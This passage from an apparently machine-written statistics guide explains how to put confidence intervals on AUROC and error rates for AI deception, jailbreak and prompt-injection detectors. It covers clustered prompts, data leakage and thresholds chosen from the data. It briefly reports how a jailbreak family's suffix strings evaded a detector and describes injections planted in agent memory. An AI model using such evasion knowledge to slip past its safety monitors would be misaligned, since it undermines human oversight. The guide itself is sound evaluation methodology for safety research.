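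Suppose the two missed transcripts do account for all the probe's wrong pairs. The share is then 1 for 48 deceptive transcripts and 0.5 for the other two, which gives a sample variance of 0.0098. For the honest transcripts, the share is 1 for half of them and 0.96 for the rest, with a variance of 0.0004. The total is

0.0098/50 + 0.0004/100 = 0.00020

The standard error is 0.0141, which matches Hanley and McNeil's formula. A different pattern of errors would change it. If two honest transcripts each scored above 40 deceptive ones, and ten other honest transcripts scored above only the two missed transcripts, the AUROC would still be 0.98, but the standard error would be 0.0117, and most of it would come from the first two honest transcripts.

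The DeLong method doesn't assume a shape for the score distributions, but it must estimate that shape from the sample. In both examples, two of the 150 transcripts determine almost all of the standard error.

Some papers call the same result the Mann–Whitney interval. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, proved that the two intervals are identical when there are no ties. They note that Qin and Hotilovac's 2008 comparison of interval methods treated them as separate methods.

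### Keeping the interval below 1

With either variance, the plain interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for the probe is 0.952 to 1.008. Cutting it off at 1 removes the impossible values but leaves the lower limit too high. An AUROC near 1 can fall much further than it can rise, so its sampling distribution is skewed towards 0.5. Hanley and McNeil warned against symmetric intervals when fewer than five of the equivalent independent pairs would be ranked wrongly. The probe has 98 equivalent pairs, of which about two would be ranked wrongly.

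The usual correction calculates the interval on the logit scale, which has no upper limit. The logit of A is ln(A / (1 − A)), and the standard error on that scale is approximately the original one divided by A(1 − A). For the probe:

logit(0.98) = 3.89

standard error = 0.0141 / (0.98 × 0.02) = 0.72

3.89 ± 1.96 × 0.72 = 2.48 to 5.31

Converting the limits back gives 0.923 to 0.995.

*A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* (Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner, 2025) adapts Wilson's method instead. The interval contains every A that is within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, with the standard error calculated at that A. This calculation keeps the ratio of the variance to A(1 − A) fixed at its estimated value. The method uses an unbiased variance estimate, because DeLong's is on average too high when scores have no ties. If the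 Hanley–McNeil variance is used, the probe's interval is 0.929 to 0.995. The paper also gives a version that uses the largest possible variance. That version is the ordinary Wilson interval for a sample the size of the smaller class.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pairs treated as independent (wrong) | 0.0020 | 0.976 to 0.984 |
| Hanley–McNeil, plain | 0.0141 | 0.952 to 1.008 |
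| Hanley–McNeil, logit | 0.0141 | 0.923 to 0.995 |
| Hanley–McNeil, Wilson-type | 0.0141 | 0.929 to 0.995 |
| Largest possible variance, Wilson-type | 0.0198 | 0.895 to 0.996 |

The correction matters more in smaller samples. Bajwa and Poesio reported an AUROC of 0.974 on the 54 transcripts in AI Liar, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.00. The plain Hanley–McNeil interval, cut off at 1, is the same to two decimals. The logit interval is 0.87 to 0.995. Both intervals treat the transcripts as independent, although each transcript shares its scenario with another.

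### The bootstrap

Many researchers use the bootstrap because it needs no variance formula. For AUROC, it resamples the 50 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts separately. Ruscio and Gera (2013) recommend a bootstrap interval for AUROC, partly because the same procedure works for weighted data, correlated samples and more than two groups.

A bootstrap interval stays between 0 and 1, but it depends heavily on the few positives that the detector ranks badly. If the two missed transcripts account for all the probe's wrong pairs, about 13% of the resamples contain neither and have an AUROC of exactly 1. The interval is roughly 0.95 to 1, so its lower limit is close to that of the plain interval. For simple proportions, Anglin corrected the bootstrap's low coverage by adding a few artificial successes and failures before resampling. Anglin suggests this correction for measures without a standard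 formula, such as the F1 score, but tested its coverage on proportions, not on AUROC.

### How often the intervals contain the true AUROC

The most detailed comparison of confidence intervals for AUROC comes from medicine. In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) compared ten intervals on simulated diagnostic studies with 40, 100 or 200 people, half of them ill. The scores were normally distributed, and the true AUROC was about 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. They ran 10,000 simulations per setting.

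The three untransformed methods did worst with few cases and a high AUROC, conditions common in detection experiments. With 40 people and a true AUROC of 0.9, coverage was 88% for an interval that Donald Bamber proposed in 1975, 89% for the plain Mann–Whitney interval, and 90% for an interval that assumes normal scores, even though the simulated scores were normal. The logit interval had coverage of up to 96% in the small samples and about 95% in the larger ones. Kottas and colleagues report that Qin and Hotilovac had earlier compared nine nonparametric intervals and recommended the logit interval and one based on empirical likelihood. They advised against the plain Mann–Whitney interval, which the statistics package SAS used by default.

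Kottas and colleagues also proposed an interval that needs only the published AUROC and the total sample size N. It is a Wald interval with the variance

A(1 − A) / (0.75N − 1)

In balanced samples, the modified Wald interval performed about as well as the logit interval, provided that a continuity correction widened it by 1/(2N) at each end in small studies. But its formula does not include the size of each class. With one positive for every nine negatives, its median coverage fell to 76%, or 78% with the correction, while the logit interval's fell only slightly below 95%. For an AUROC of 0.98 on a test set of 15 deceptive and 135 honest transcripts, the modified Wald standard error is 0.013, as it would be for any other split of 150 transcripts. The Hanley–McNeil standard error is 0.026.

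The logit interval's median coverage fell to 89% when the positives' scores varied less than the negatives', and was also too low when the positives' scores varied much more. The second case is plausible for deception, since a probe may give very high scores to blatant lies and ordinary scores to subtle ones.

The DeLong interval is less reliable with smaller samples and higher AUROCs. Kampf and colleagues ran simulations with a true AUROC of about 0.92, and the interval contained that value in only 79% of runs with ten positives and ten negatives, compared with 94% with 100 of each. In about 9% of the smaller samples, every positive scores above every negative, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 1.

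The Wilson-type interval of Schüürhuis and colleagues maintained good coverage over a wider range of AUROC values than the intervals they compared it with. With 15 in each group and equal spread, its coverage fell below 92.5% only when the true AUROC was above 0.85. The coverage of two intervals that use the DeLong variance fell below that level at a true AUROC of about 0.8. Schüürhuis and colleagues tested AUROC values up to 0.95 and describe coverage for values near 1 as an open problem.

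For most detection experiments, the DeLong variance with a logit transformation is a reasonable choice. Readers who have only the published AUROC and class sizes can use the Hanley–McNeil variance instead. None of these simulations tested a true AUROC of 0.98, so the probe's lower limit of 0.923 is approximate. A safety case that relies on the AUROC should use the lower limit of 0.895, which is calculated from the largest possible variance.

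Such an interval describes one trained detector and gives little information about the method that produced it. Kampf and colleagues trained logistic regression models with 100 input variables on 800 cases and tested them on 200. The DeLong interval contained the fitted model's own AUROC in about 95% of runs. It contained the AUROC of a model with the correct coefficients in only 68% of runs, because noise in the fitted coefficients lowered the fitted model's AUROC. An activation probe can have thousands of inputs and far fewer training examples, so a low AUROC for one probe is weak evidence that the activations lack the relevant information.

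### When every positive scores above every negative

Suppose the probe had ranked all 50 deceptive transcripts above all 100 honest ones. The estimated AUROC would be 1, and most of the methods would break down:

- The Hanley–McNeil and DeLong variances are both zero, so the plain interval runs from 1 to 1.
- Every bootstrap resample is also perfectly separated, so the bootstrap interval has no width either.
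- The logit of 1 is infinite, so the logit interval is undefined.
- The modified Wald interval has no width without its continuity correction. With it, the lower limit is 1 − 1/(2N), or 0.997.

The last result looks like a usable interval but is much too optimistic. Its entire width comes from the correction, which is a small adjustment for the fact that counts are whole numbers.

Software can even report an interval that excludes the estimate. The statistics package Stata printed a 95% interval of 0.00023 to 0.05006 for a user who had 109 observations and an estimated AUROC of 1. That interval implied a detector far worse than chance. Marchenko (2009) replied to the user in *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*.

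A perfect AUROC on training data is little evidence that a model will work on new cases, whatever its confidence interval. Kampf and colleagues tried to predict coronary artery disease from 648 features of patients' electrocardiograms. In a subsample of 100 examinations, the model separated its training cases perfectly, and all four confidence intervals they computed were 1 to 1. On the test cases, its AUROC was 0.378, below the 0.5 expected by chance, with a DeLong interval of 0.21 to 0.54. When there are more features than cases, a model can usually separate its training data even if the features are uninformative.

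If the separation occurs on a proper test split, a valid lower bound follows from the same reasoning as for a detector with no misses. Match each of the 50 deceptive transcripts with a different honest one, and ignore the other 50 honest transcripts. The 50 pairs have no transcripts in common, so they are independent, and each is in the right order with a probability of at most A. Perfect separation requires all 50 to be in the right order, so

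P(perfect separation) ≤ A^50

If the true AUROC were below 0.942, this probability would be less than 5%, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.942. In general, the bound is 0.05^(1/s), where s is the size of the smaller class. It requires no assumption about the shape of the score distributions.

A two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for this error, which gives a lower limit of 0.929. When the samples separate completely, Schüürhuis and colleagues substitute the largest possible variance. Their lower limit is then s / (s + 3.84), which is also 0.929 for 50 transcripts.

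The required sample sizes are also the same as for the FNR. If a detector separates the classes perfectly, claiming an AUROC above 0.95 requires at least 59 transcripts in each class, and claiming one above 0.99 requires at least 299. Once honest transcripts outnumber deceptive ones, adding more honest transcripts doesn't improve the bound.

A narrower interval requires an assumption about the scores. Newcombe (2005), in *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann–Whitney statistic*, evaluated several approximate methods for U divided by the number of pairs. One way to get an interval here is to combine Wilson's idea with the Hanley–McNeil formula. The calculation uses the variance that each possible AUROC would imply, including its values of Q1 and Q2, because the variance estimated at an AUROC of 1 is zero. For the perfectly separated probe, the lower limit is 0.962.

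The difference between 0.929 and 0.962 comes entirely from the exponential assumption. The lower figure allows for a small group of deceptive transcripts that score below every honest one, while the exponential model makes such a group very unlikely. A probe could produce such a group if it detects most forms of deception but does not respond at all to one rare form. Fifty transcripts with no examples of that form give no evidence about it, so a safety claim should not assume the probe detects it. The researchers could report "AUROC 1.00 (all 50 positives scored above all 100 negatives; one-sided 95% lower bound 0.942)."

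## When prompts are not independent

The intervals for error rates and AUROC assume that each transcript is an independent draw. Suppose the researchers who built the hypothetical probe wrote 10 templates for deceptive situations and filled each one with five sets of names and details. This gives them 50 deceptive transcripts but only 10 situations. If the probe fails on one situation, it will probably miss all five transcripts based on it.

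In the extreme case, the five transcripts from a template always have the same outcome. If the true FNR is 10%, the Wilson interval for 50 transcripts then contains 10% only when the probe fails on exactly one template. The interval therefore contains the true FNR in 39% of experiments, compared with 97% when the transcripts are independent.

### How related items enter a test set

Attack collections often repeat one request many times. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 12 families of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. One family, SAA, has 500 prompts that make the same harmful request and differ mainly in their final string of characters. One detector on Llama-2 gave these prompts such similar scores that slightly lowering the threshold raised the share it caught from 11% to 100%, while the FPR rose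 only from 5.4% to 7.6%.

Researchers also collect many responses to the same prompt. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran 9,968 prompts through 16 language models with several attack techniques to produce 563,216 prompt–response pairs for training. Their separate test set has 42,899 rows from 1,400 source items, and every row has the label of its source item.

Each step of an agent transcript can become a separate row in a dataset. The test data in *DriftNet* (2026), which detects prompt injections, have 9,796 labelled steps from 1,722 transcripts. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads. A language model can also turn one example into several by paraphrasing it. For *PIDS-Bench* (2026), another test of injection detectors, GPT-4o-mini wrote three paraphrases of each real example of two rare types of attack. These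 paraphrases make up 801 of the 2,070 injections in the test set.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two items from the same group. If p is the true FNR, the probability that the probe misses both of two transcripts from one template is

P(both missed) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If a probe has an FNR of 10%, the chance that it misses both of two transcripts from the same template is 1% when the correlation between misses, ρ, is 0, and 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. In the second case, once the probe has missed one transcript, it has a 55% chance of missing the other.

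The correlation increases the variance of the observed FNR. Each of the n transcripts has a variance of p(1 − p), and it has a covariance of ρp(1 − p) with each of the m − 1 others from its template. Adding these terms and dividing by n² gives

variance = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The second bracket is called the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent transcripts that would give the same precision. For 50 transcripts from 10 templates of five, with ρ = 0.5:

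design effect = 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

effective sample size = 50/3 = 16.7

The 50 transcripts therefore provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. Putting 16.7 into the Wilson formula in place of 50 gives an approximate interval of 0.5% to 24.7% for the probe's FNR, instead of 1.1% to 13.5%.

The table gives the effective sample size for other designs.

| Design | Transcripts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
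|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 templates, 1 transcript each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 templates, 5 transcripts each | 50 | 36 | 17 | 10 |
| 5 templates, 10 transcripts each | 50 | 26 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 templates, 100 transcripts each | 1,000 | 92 | 20 | 10 |

The effective sample size can't exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, the correlation between results from the same template, however many times researchers fill each template. With 10 templates and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 20, and increasing the number of transcripts from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective sample size only from about 17 to about 20.

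This calculation depends on ρ, which researchers rarely know, and two misses are far too few to estimate it. Researchers can take a value from earlier data of the same kind, or show how the interval changes over a plausible range of ρ values.

### Intervals for grouped data

The simplest remedy is to average within groups by calculating the share of misses for each template and treating the 10 shares as the sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this when a model answers each question several times. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Averaging gives every group the same weight, so when groups differ in size, the result is the FNR for an average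 template rather than an average transcript.

Miller also brought clustered standard errors, which social scientists already used, to language-model evaluations. The method keeps the overall rate and corrects its standard error:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, and s̄ is the observed FNR. The sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If items in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

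Miller computed clustered standard errors for real evaluations of Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one. The MGSM ratio implies a design effect of 3.5 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.28.

The correction is unreliable when there are few misses. The hypothetical probe has only two, so the estimate of dependence depends entirely on whether both happened to come from the same template. The standard error rises from 2.8 to 3.8 percentage points if they did and falls to 2.6 if they did not.

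Another remedy is to resample whole groups in a bootstrap. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides this in a Python library. The method also works for AUROC, even when a group contains both positives and negatives. For AI Liar, this means resampling the 27 scenarios, each with both of its transcripts. The resulting interval may be narrower than the usual one, because if a scenario raises the scores of both its transcripts, the two effects on AUROC partly cancel. The FNR on AI Liar needs no correction for shared scenarios, because each deceptive transcript comes from a different scenario.

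But resampling groups can't add kinds of failure that are missing from the sample. If both of the probe's misses come from one template, about 35% of the resamples leave that template out and have an FNR of zero. The resulting interval is 0% to 12%, whereas the design-effect calculation put the upper limit near 25%.

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the dependence and the error rate together. In the version Bowyer and colleagues used, each group has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. A parameter d controls how closely the group rates cluster around the overall rate, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d). Their short program draws 10,000 pairs of values for the overall rate and d from a prior distribution, weights each pair by how well it predicts the data, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values for the overall rate.

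Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated evaluations with 2, 6, 20 or 60 groups of five questions. When there were few groups, clustered standard errors and methods that ignored the groups both gave intervals with coverage below the stated level. Only the hierarchical Bayesian model had the right coverage for every number of groups. As in their main experiment, the simulated data came from that model's own prior, but with other distributions of true rates its intervals generally still did no worse than those based on the central limit theorem. A detector's developers would need to check how much their interval depends on the prior for d, because 10 templates with one or two failures provide little information about it.

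If the probe misses nothing, the clustered standard error and the group bootstrap both give an interval of zero width. Counting failed templates still gives a valid bound without any assumption about ρ, where a template fails if the probe misses at least one of its transcripts. With no failures in 10 independent templates, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the template failure rate is 25.9%. This also bounds the FNR, which can't exceed the template failure rate because templates that don't fail contribute no misses. The bound for 50 independent transcripts was 5.8%.

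### Related items on both sides of a split

Dependence can also bias the estimate itself. If one filling of a template is in the training data and another is in the test data, the probe may score well by detecting the template, without having learned anything about deception. Jeon and colleagues therefore kept all responses to a question in the same split. Otherwise, their classifier could have learned which questions tend to produce harmful responses and classified another model's response in the test data by its question.

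Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, also split their data by question. They studied hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, and generated ten answers to each question. They warn that splitting by answer, as the released code for HARP, an earlier detector, does, can inflate the reported performance, a problem called leakage.

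Leakage can produce a nearly perfect detector even when there is nothing to detect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control experiment with two models fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe still distinguished them with an AUROC close to 1. Short or formulaic responses had produced almost identical activations, and these near-duplicates appeared in both the training and test data. Keeping each cluster of near-duplicates entirely within either the training or the test data removed the leak.

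Overlap between training and test sets doesn't always inflate a result. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that 207 of the 969 requests in a published test set for predicting refusals were also in its training set. An activation probe had an AUROC of 0.934 on the full test set and 0.942 on the 762 requests that weren't in the training set. Researchers who find an overlap should report both figures, as Gao did.

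Related items are sometimes hard to find after the data have been mixed. *Gate AI* (2026) groups prompts whose five-character fragments overlap by at least 80%, then compares the detector's score under random and grouped splits. The difference estimates the leakage. If the search finds no groups, the two kinds of split are the same and the comparison is uninformative. A search for shared characters will also miss paraphrases in different words, so it's safer to record each item's source when creating it.

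Even with a properly grouped split, a detector can score well by learning which kinds of prompts attract more unsafe responses. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026), simple classifiers that saw only the prompt predicted whether the response was safe with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.83, although no prompt was on both sides of the split. When each safe response was paired with an unsafe response to the same prompt, the AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.55. Sharma and colleagues address this problem by also reporting a within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question. A detector that gives all ten answers to each question the same score gets 0.5 on this measure, however high its ordinary AUROC.

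### Error rates per row and per task

Suppose an agent completes a harmless task in ten steps. A monitor scores each step, and a person reviews the whole task if the monitor flags any step. The false-alarm rate per step may be 5%, but the reviewer's workload depends on the false-alarm rate per task.

If the steps are independent and each has a false-alarm probability of p, the probability that none of n steps raises an alarm is (1 − p)^n. The false-alarm rate per task is therefore

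1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, Gao calculates that this is 22.6% for 5 steps, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20.

Steps in the same task are seldom independent, but the rate per task always lies between two limits:

p ≤ rate per task ≤ min(1, np)

If a task has ten steps and the false alarm rate per step is 5%, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% when false alarms always occur together, so that a task has an alarm at every step or at none, and 50% when no task has more than one. Testing more steps would make the estimate of the rate per step more precise but would not narrow this range, because the rate per step does not depend on how alarms are grouped. To guarantee a rate per task of at most 5% without assuming independence, the monitor needs a rate per step of at most 0.5%.

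Correlation between turns has the opposite effect on misses, making the detector more likely to miss the whole transcript. Suppose a deceptive transcript has five suspicious turns and the detector has a 30% chance of missing each one. It would miss all five in only 0.24% of such transcripts if the misses were independent, but in 30% of them if it always missed either all five or none. Calculating a low FNR per transcript from the FNR per turn therefore assumes that misses are independent, which they usually aren't when the turns are related.

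Researchers can avoid the problem by counting each task, instead of each step, as one observation. They give each harmless task the highest score of any of its steps and count the tasks that exceed the threshold. A test with 1,000 steps from 100 harmless tasks then has 100 negatives, and ordinary binomial intervals apply if the tasks are independent.

### Declaring the independent unit

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. Tehabsim and colleagues wanted to know whether a detector did poorly on SAA because the attack had been tested with only one request, so they applied it to 850 different requests. Detection remained at 11% on Llama-2 and below 1% on Llama-3. Removing the string at the end of each prompt raised detection to 94% and 97%, respectively. The 850 prompts support a claim about new requests that use this attack, but they count as only one example for a claim about new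 kinds of attack.

A broader claim requires larger groups of prompts, which leaves fewer groups. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, keeps variants of the same trick question together in one family. Its test set has 252 items in each subject but only 42 families. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests probes on types of scenario that were absent from their training data, and runs Chinese and English versions separately so that translations don't leak between training and test data. This is a harder test of generalisation, but it has only eight types of scenario.

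Gao recommends deciding before testing which items count as the same case and what unit an alarm applies to. Items that count as the same case must stay together when the data is split into training, calibration and test sets, and when it is resampled. The alarm unit is whatever a reviewer must examine or a system must stop, such as a request or a whole task. One template may produce many tasks, so the case and the alarm unit can differ.

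Researchers should make these choices before they collect data, partly because if they choose later, they could favour whichever unit gives the narrowest interval. The choice of unit also affects what they should collect. If the template is the unit, researchers who hope to claim an FNR below 5% after no misses should write 59 templates and use each once, rather than write 12 and use each five times.

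When prompts are not independent, researchers should record the template, source prompt and task for every row. Miller suggests publishing the number of groups beside the number of items. For a hypothetical probe, this would read: "2 misses in 50 deceptive transcripts from 10 templates, with both misses from the same template."

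## Why a threshold chosen from data needs its own calibration split

The binomial intervals for error rates are valid only if researchers fixed the threshold before they saw the test transcripts. Researchers often instead compute the error rates at every possible threshold, pick the threshold that looks best, and report its error rates on the same data. A common rule in medicine is to maximise the Youden index (TPR plus specificity minus one), which is the same as minimising the sum of FNR and FPR.

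A threshold chosen this way fits the sample partly by chance, so the error rates measured on that sample are too low on average. Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all*, calls this problem threshold overfitting and concludes from a review of the methods literature that diagnostic studies seldom acknowledge it.

### A toy example with ten scores

Suppose a detector gives honest transcripts scores from 0 to 10 and deceptive transcripts scores from 5 to 15, with every value in each range equally likely. For a threshold t between 5 and 10, the true error rates are

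FNR = (t − 5)/10

FPR = (10 − t)/10

They add up to 50% whatever t is, so by the Youden index no threshold in this range is better than any other. Researchers who don't know this collect five transcripts of each kind:

- honest: 1.2, 3.5, 4.8, 6.2, 8.7
- deceptive: 6.6, 7.9, 9.4, 11.8, 13.9

| Threshold | Observed FNR | Observed FPR | Observed sum | True FNR | True FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
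| 5.5 | 0% | 40% | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| 6.4 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 14% | 36% |
| 7.0 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 8.2 | 40% | 20% | 60% | 32% | 18% |
| 9.0 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

The researchers choose 6.4 and report an FNR of 0% and an FPR of 20%, but the true rates are 14% and 36%. The threshold looks good because it falls between an honest transcript's score of 6.2 and a deceptive transcript's score of 6.6, and that gap arose by chance in this sample of ten transcripts.

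In another sample the gap will be somewhere else. Suppose the next five honest transcripts score 0.9, 2.7, 5.6, 6.8 and 7.2, and the next five deceptive ones score 5.9, 8.0, 10.3, 12.2 and 14.6. With the threshold at 6.4, the detector misses one deceptive transcript and raises two false alarms, so the observed miss and false-alarm rates add up to 60%. Researchers who had only this second sample would choose a threshold of about 7.6 and would also report a sum of 20%.

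Averaged over all possible samples of this size, the lowest observed sum is 26%, although the true sum is always 50%. With 50 transcripts of each kind the average is 41%, and with 500 of each it is 47%. These are biases of about 24, 9 and 3 percentage points, so ten times as much data cuts the bias to roughly a third. The bias shrinks faster for a detector that has a single best threshold, because in a large sample only thresholds close to the best one can have a lower observed sum by chance.

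### How large the bias is

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, measured the bias on simulated diagnostic tests. In their basic scenario, test results were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, around a mean of 100 for healthy people and 120 for ill people. The best threshold is 110, where sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. They drew 2,000 samples of each size and, in each sample, chose the threshold with the highest Youden index.

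With 20 ill and 20 healthy people, the median estimates of sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, while the true values were 84%. For a detector, this would mean reporting error rates of 10% instead of 16%. In 60% of these samples, the estimates were more than 5 points too high. With 100 people in each group, the medians fell to 86%, but 27% of the samples still gave an overestimate of more than 5 points. The shape of the score distributions made little difference on average. The ratio of ill to healthy people mattered more, because the rate measured on the smaller group had the larger bias. When 10% of the people were ill, the median bias was 5.9 points for sensitivity and 3.6 for specificity.

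The study, which is also a chapter of the doctoral thesis Leeflang (2008), *Systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, includes a check on published research. It used five systematic reviews to compare studies that fixed their thresholds beforehand with studies that chose them from the data. The measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in ill people divided by the odds in healthy people. This ratio was 1.71 times as high in the studies that chose their thresholds from the data (95% interval 1.04 to 2.82), which is equivalent to raising both sensitivity and specificity from 84% to 87.4%. The evidence is weak because the interval nearly includes 1 and the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways.

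Two later studies used real patients' answers. In *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*, Bhandari, Levis and colleagues (2021) used 13,255 records from the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS), a questionnaire that gives each woman a whole-number score. Of these women, 1,625 had major depression. They treated the whole database as the population, in which the best cutoff was a score of 11 or higher, with a sensitivity of 78.7% and a specificity of 83.4%. Bhandari and colleagues then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and chose the best cutoff in each by the Youden index.

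Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, repeated the exercise with another questionnaire, the PHQ-9. Their database had 44,503 participants from 100 studies, 4,541 of them with major depression, and the best cutoff was 8 or higher. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the average estimate at the chosen cutoff and the population's value at its best cutoff.

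| Sample size | EPDS sensitivity | EPDS specificity | PHQ-9 sensitivity | PHQ-9 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.5 | −1.3 | +6.4 | +0.6 |
| 200 | +4.2 | −1.1 | +4.9 | −0.3 |
| 500 | +1.8 | −1.0 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | +1.4 | −1.0 | +1.8 | −0.6 |

Almost all of the bias is in sensitivity, because few participants were depressed. A sample of 100 contained only about 12 depressed participants in the EPDS study and 10 in the PHQ-9 study. In EPDS samples of 100, the average reported FNR was 14.8%, compared with 21.3% in the population. The samples of 500 had 50 to 60 positives each, which is closer to the hypothetical probe's test set, and their bias was about 2 points. If the probe's researchers chose its threshold on their 150 transcripts, a bias of 2 points would matter a great deal, because their reported FNR is only 4%.

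In both studies, the bias came from choosing the cutoff from the sample. When every sample used the population's best cutoff instead of its own, the average sensitivity and specificity were close to the true values at every sample size. For the PHQ-9, the largest difference was 0.8 points. Individual estimates from small samples were still imprecise.

### A wrong threshold and an overstated accuracy

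A threshold chosen from a small sample may be far from the best one, which affects whoever uses the detector later. The accuracy reported for it may also be too high, which misleads readers about how well the detector works.

In EPDS samples of 100 participants, the chosen cutoff ranged from 5 to 17, and only 30% of samples produced the population's best cutoff of 11. In samples of 1,000, the range narrowed to 8 to 13, and 71% produced the best cutoff. For the PHQ-9, the chosen cutoff ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000, and even among the larger samples only a third produced the best cutoff.

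Researchers can mistake this variation for a real difference between groups of people. Bhandari and colleagues reviewed 14 recent EPDS studies, which recommended cutoffs from 8 to 13. Thirteen of the abstracts gave results only for the cutoff that performed best. Many of the studies suggested that their patients needed a different cutoff, and none mentioned that chance or the way the cutoff was chosen might explain the difference. Researchers who choose a different threshold for a probe on each language model they study could make the same mistake.

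The published bias figures combine the two errors. Both studies compared a sample's accuracy at its chosen cutoff with the population's accuracy at the best cutoff. Someone who adopts the chosen cutoff will get the population's accuracy at that cutoff, which this comparison leaves out. In EPDS samples of 100 where the chosen cutoff was between 5 and 8, sensitivity was 16.0 points above the population value at the best cutoff, and specificity was 19.6 points below it. Much of that difference is real, because a low cutoff catches more cases and produces more false alarms.

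In EPDS samples of 100, the Youden index at the sample's chosen cutoff averaged about 5 points above the highest value any cutoff achieves in the population. Someone who adopts the sample's cutoff should therefore expect the index to drop by at least about 5 points in the population.

The two errors also need different remedies. Testing the chosen threshold on new data gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy but does not improve the threshold. Improving it requires more data for choosing it or a better method of choosing. Leeflang and colleagues suggest at least 100 people with the disease and 100 without as a rule of thumb.

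### Training, calibration and test data

The standard solution is to divide the labelled data into three parts and give each a single purpose.

| Split | What researchers do with it | What they must not do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the detector and choose its settings, such as the layer a probe reads | Set the threshold or report error rates |
| Calibration | Set the threshold for the finished detector | Change the detector or report error rates |
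| Test | Measure the error rates once | Change the detector or the threshold |

The threshold needs to be chosen on data that wasn't used to train the detector, because a detector separates its training examples better than it separates new ones. A probe with thousands of inputs may give very low scores to nearly all the honest transcripts in its training data. A threshold set just above those scores would cause many false alarms on new honest transcripts, which score higher.

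Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used separate data for each of these steps when they tested lie detectors for language models at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained one of their probes on true and false factual statements and chose its layer and other settings on 3,000 samples of prompted lying and honesty. They then set its threshold on ordinary responses to a public set of instructions called Alpaca. The main test used about 5,000 further samples, which shared no questions or system prompts with the 3,000.

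Once researchers have frozen the threshold, the ordinary binomial interval is valid on the test split. The binomial model requires that one transcript's score not affect whether another counts as a miss, which holds when the transcripts are independent and the threshold is fixed. This fails if the researchers choose the threshold from the test scores. In the toy example, if a deceptive transcript had scored 6.3 instead of 6.6, it would not have been a miss, because the researchers would have lowered the threshold to catch it.

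The interval describes the threshold that the researchers chose, whether or not it was a good choice. *MEMSAD* (2026), which presents a detector for malicious text planted in an AI agent's memory, set its threshold on 200 benign samples and tested it on 1,000 others. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval for the FPR was 0% to 0.4%. Researchers who want to know how often their detector raises false alarms need only this interval. The paper also bounds the probability that the observed FPR differs from the FPR at the ideal threshold by more than a given amount. That bound has one term for the size of the test set and another for the size of the calibration set, so more test data cannot remove the error in the threshold. For a difference of one percentage point, the bound is above 1, which gives no information.

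The test split gives a valid interval only once. If the researchers see a disappointing FNR, lower the threshold and measure again on the same transcripts, they have used the test split for calibration and need new data to test the new threshold.

### When no calibration split is needed

Researchers don't need a calibration split if they fixed the threshold without using the data. One of Cooney and colleagues' detectors was a language model that rated, from 0 to 10, its confidence that another model had lied. They counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie, a cutoff they chose by judgement instead of tuning. All their labelled samples could therefore serve as test data for this detector. A threshold chosen this way may not be the best available, and choosing one this way rarely suits probes, because a probe's scores have no natural scale.

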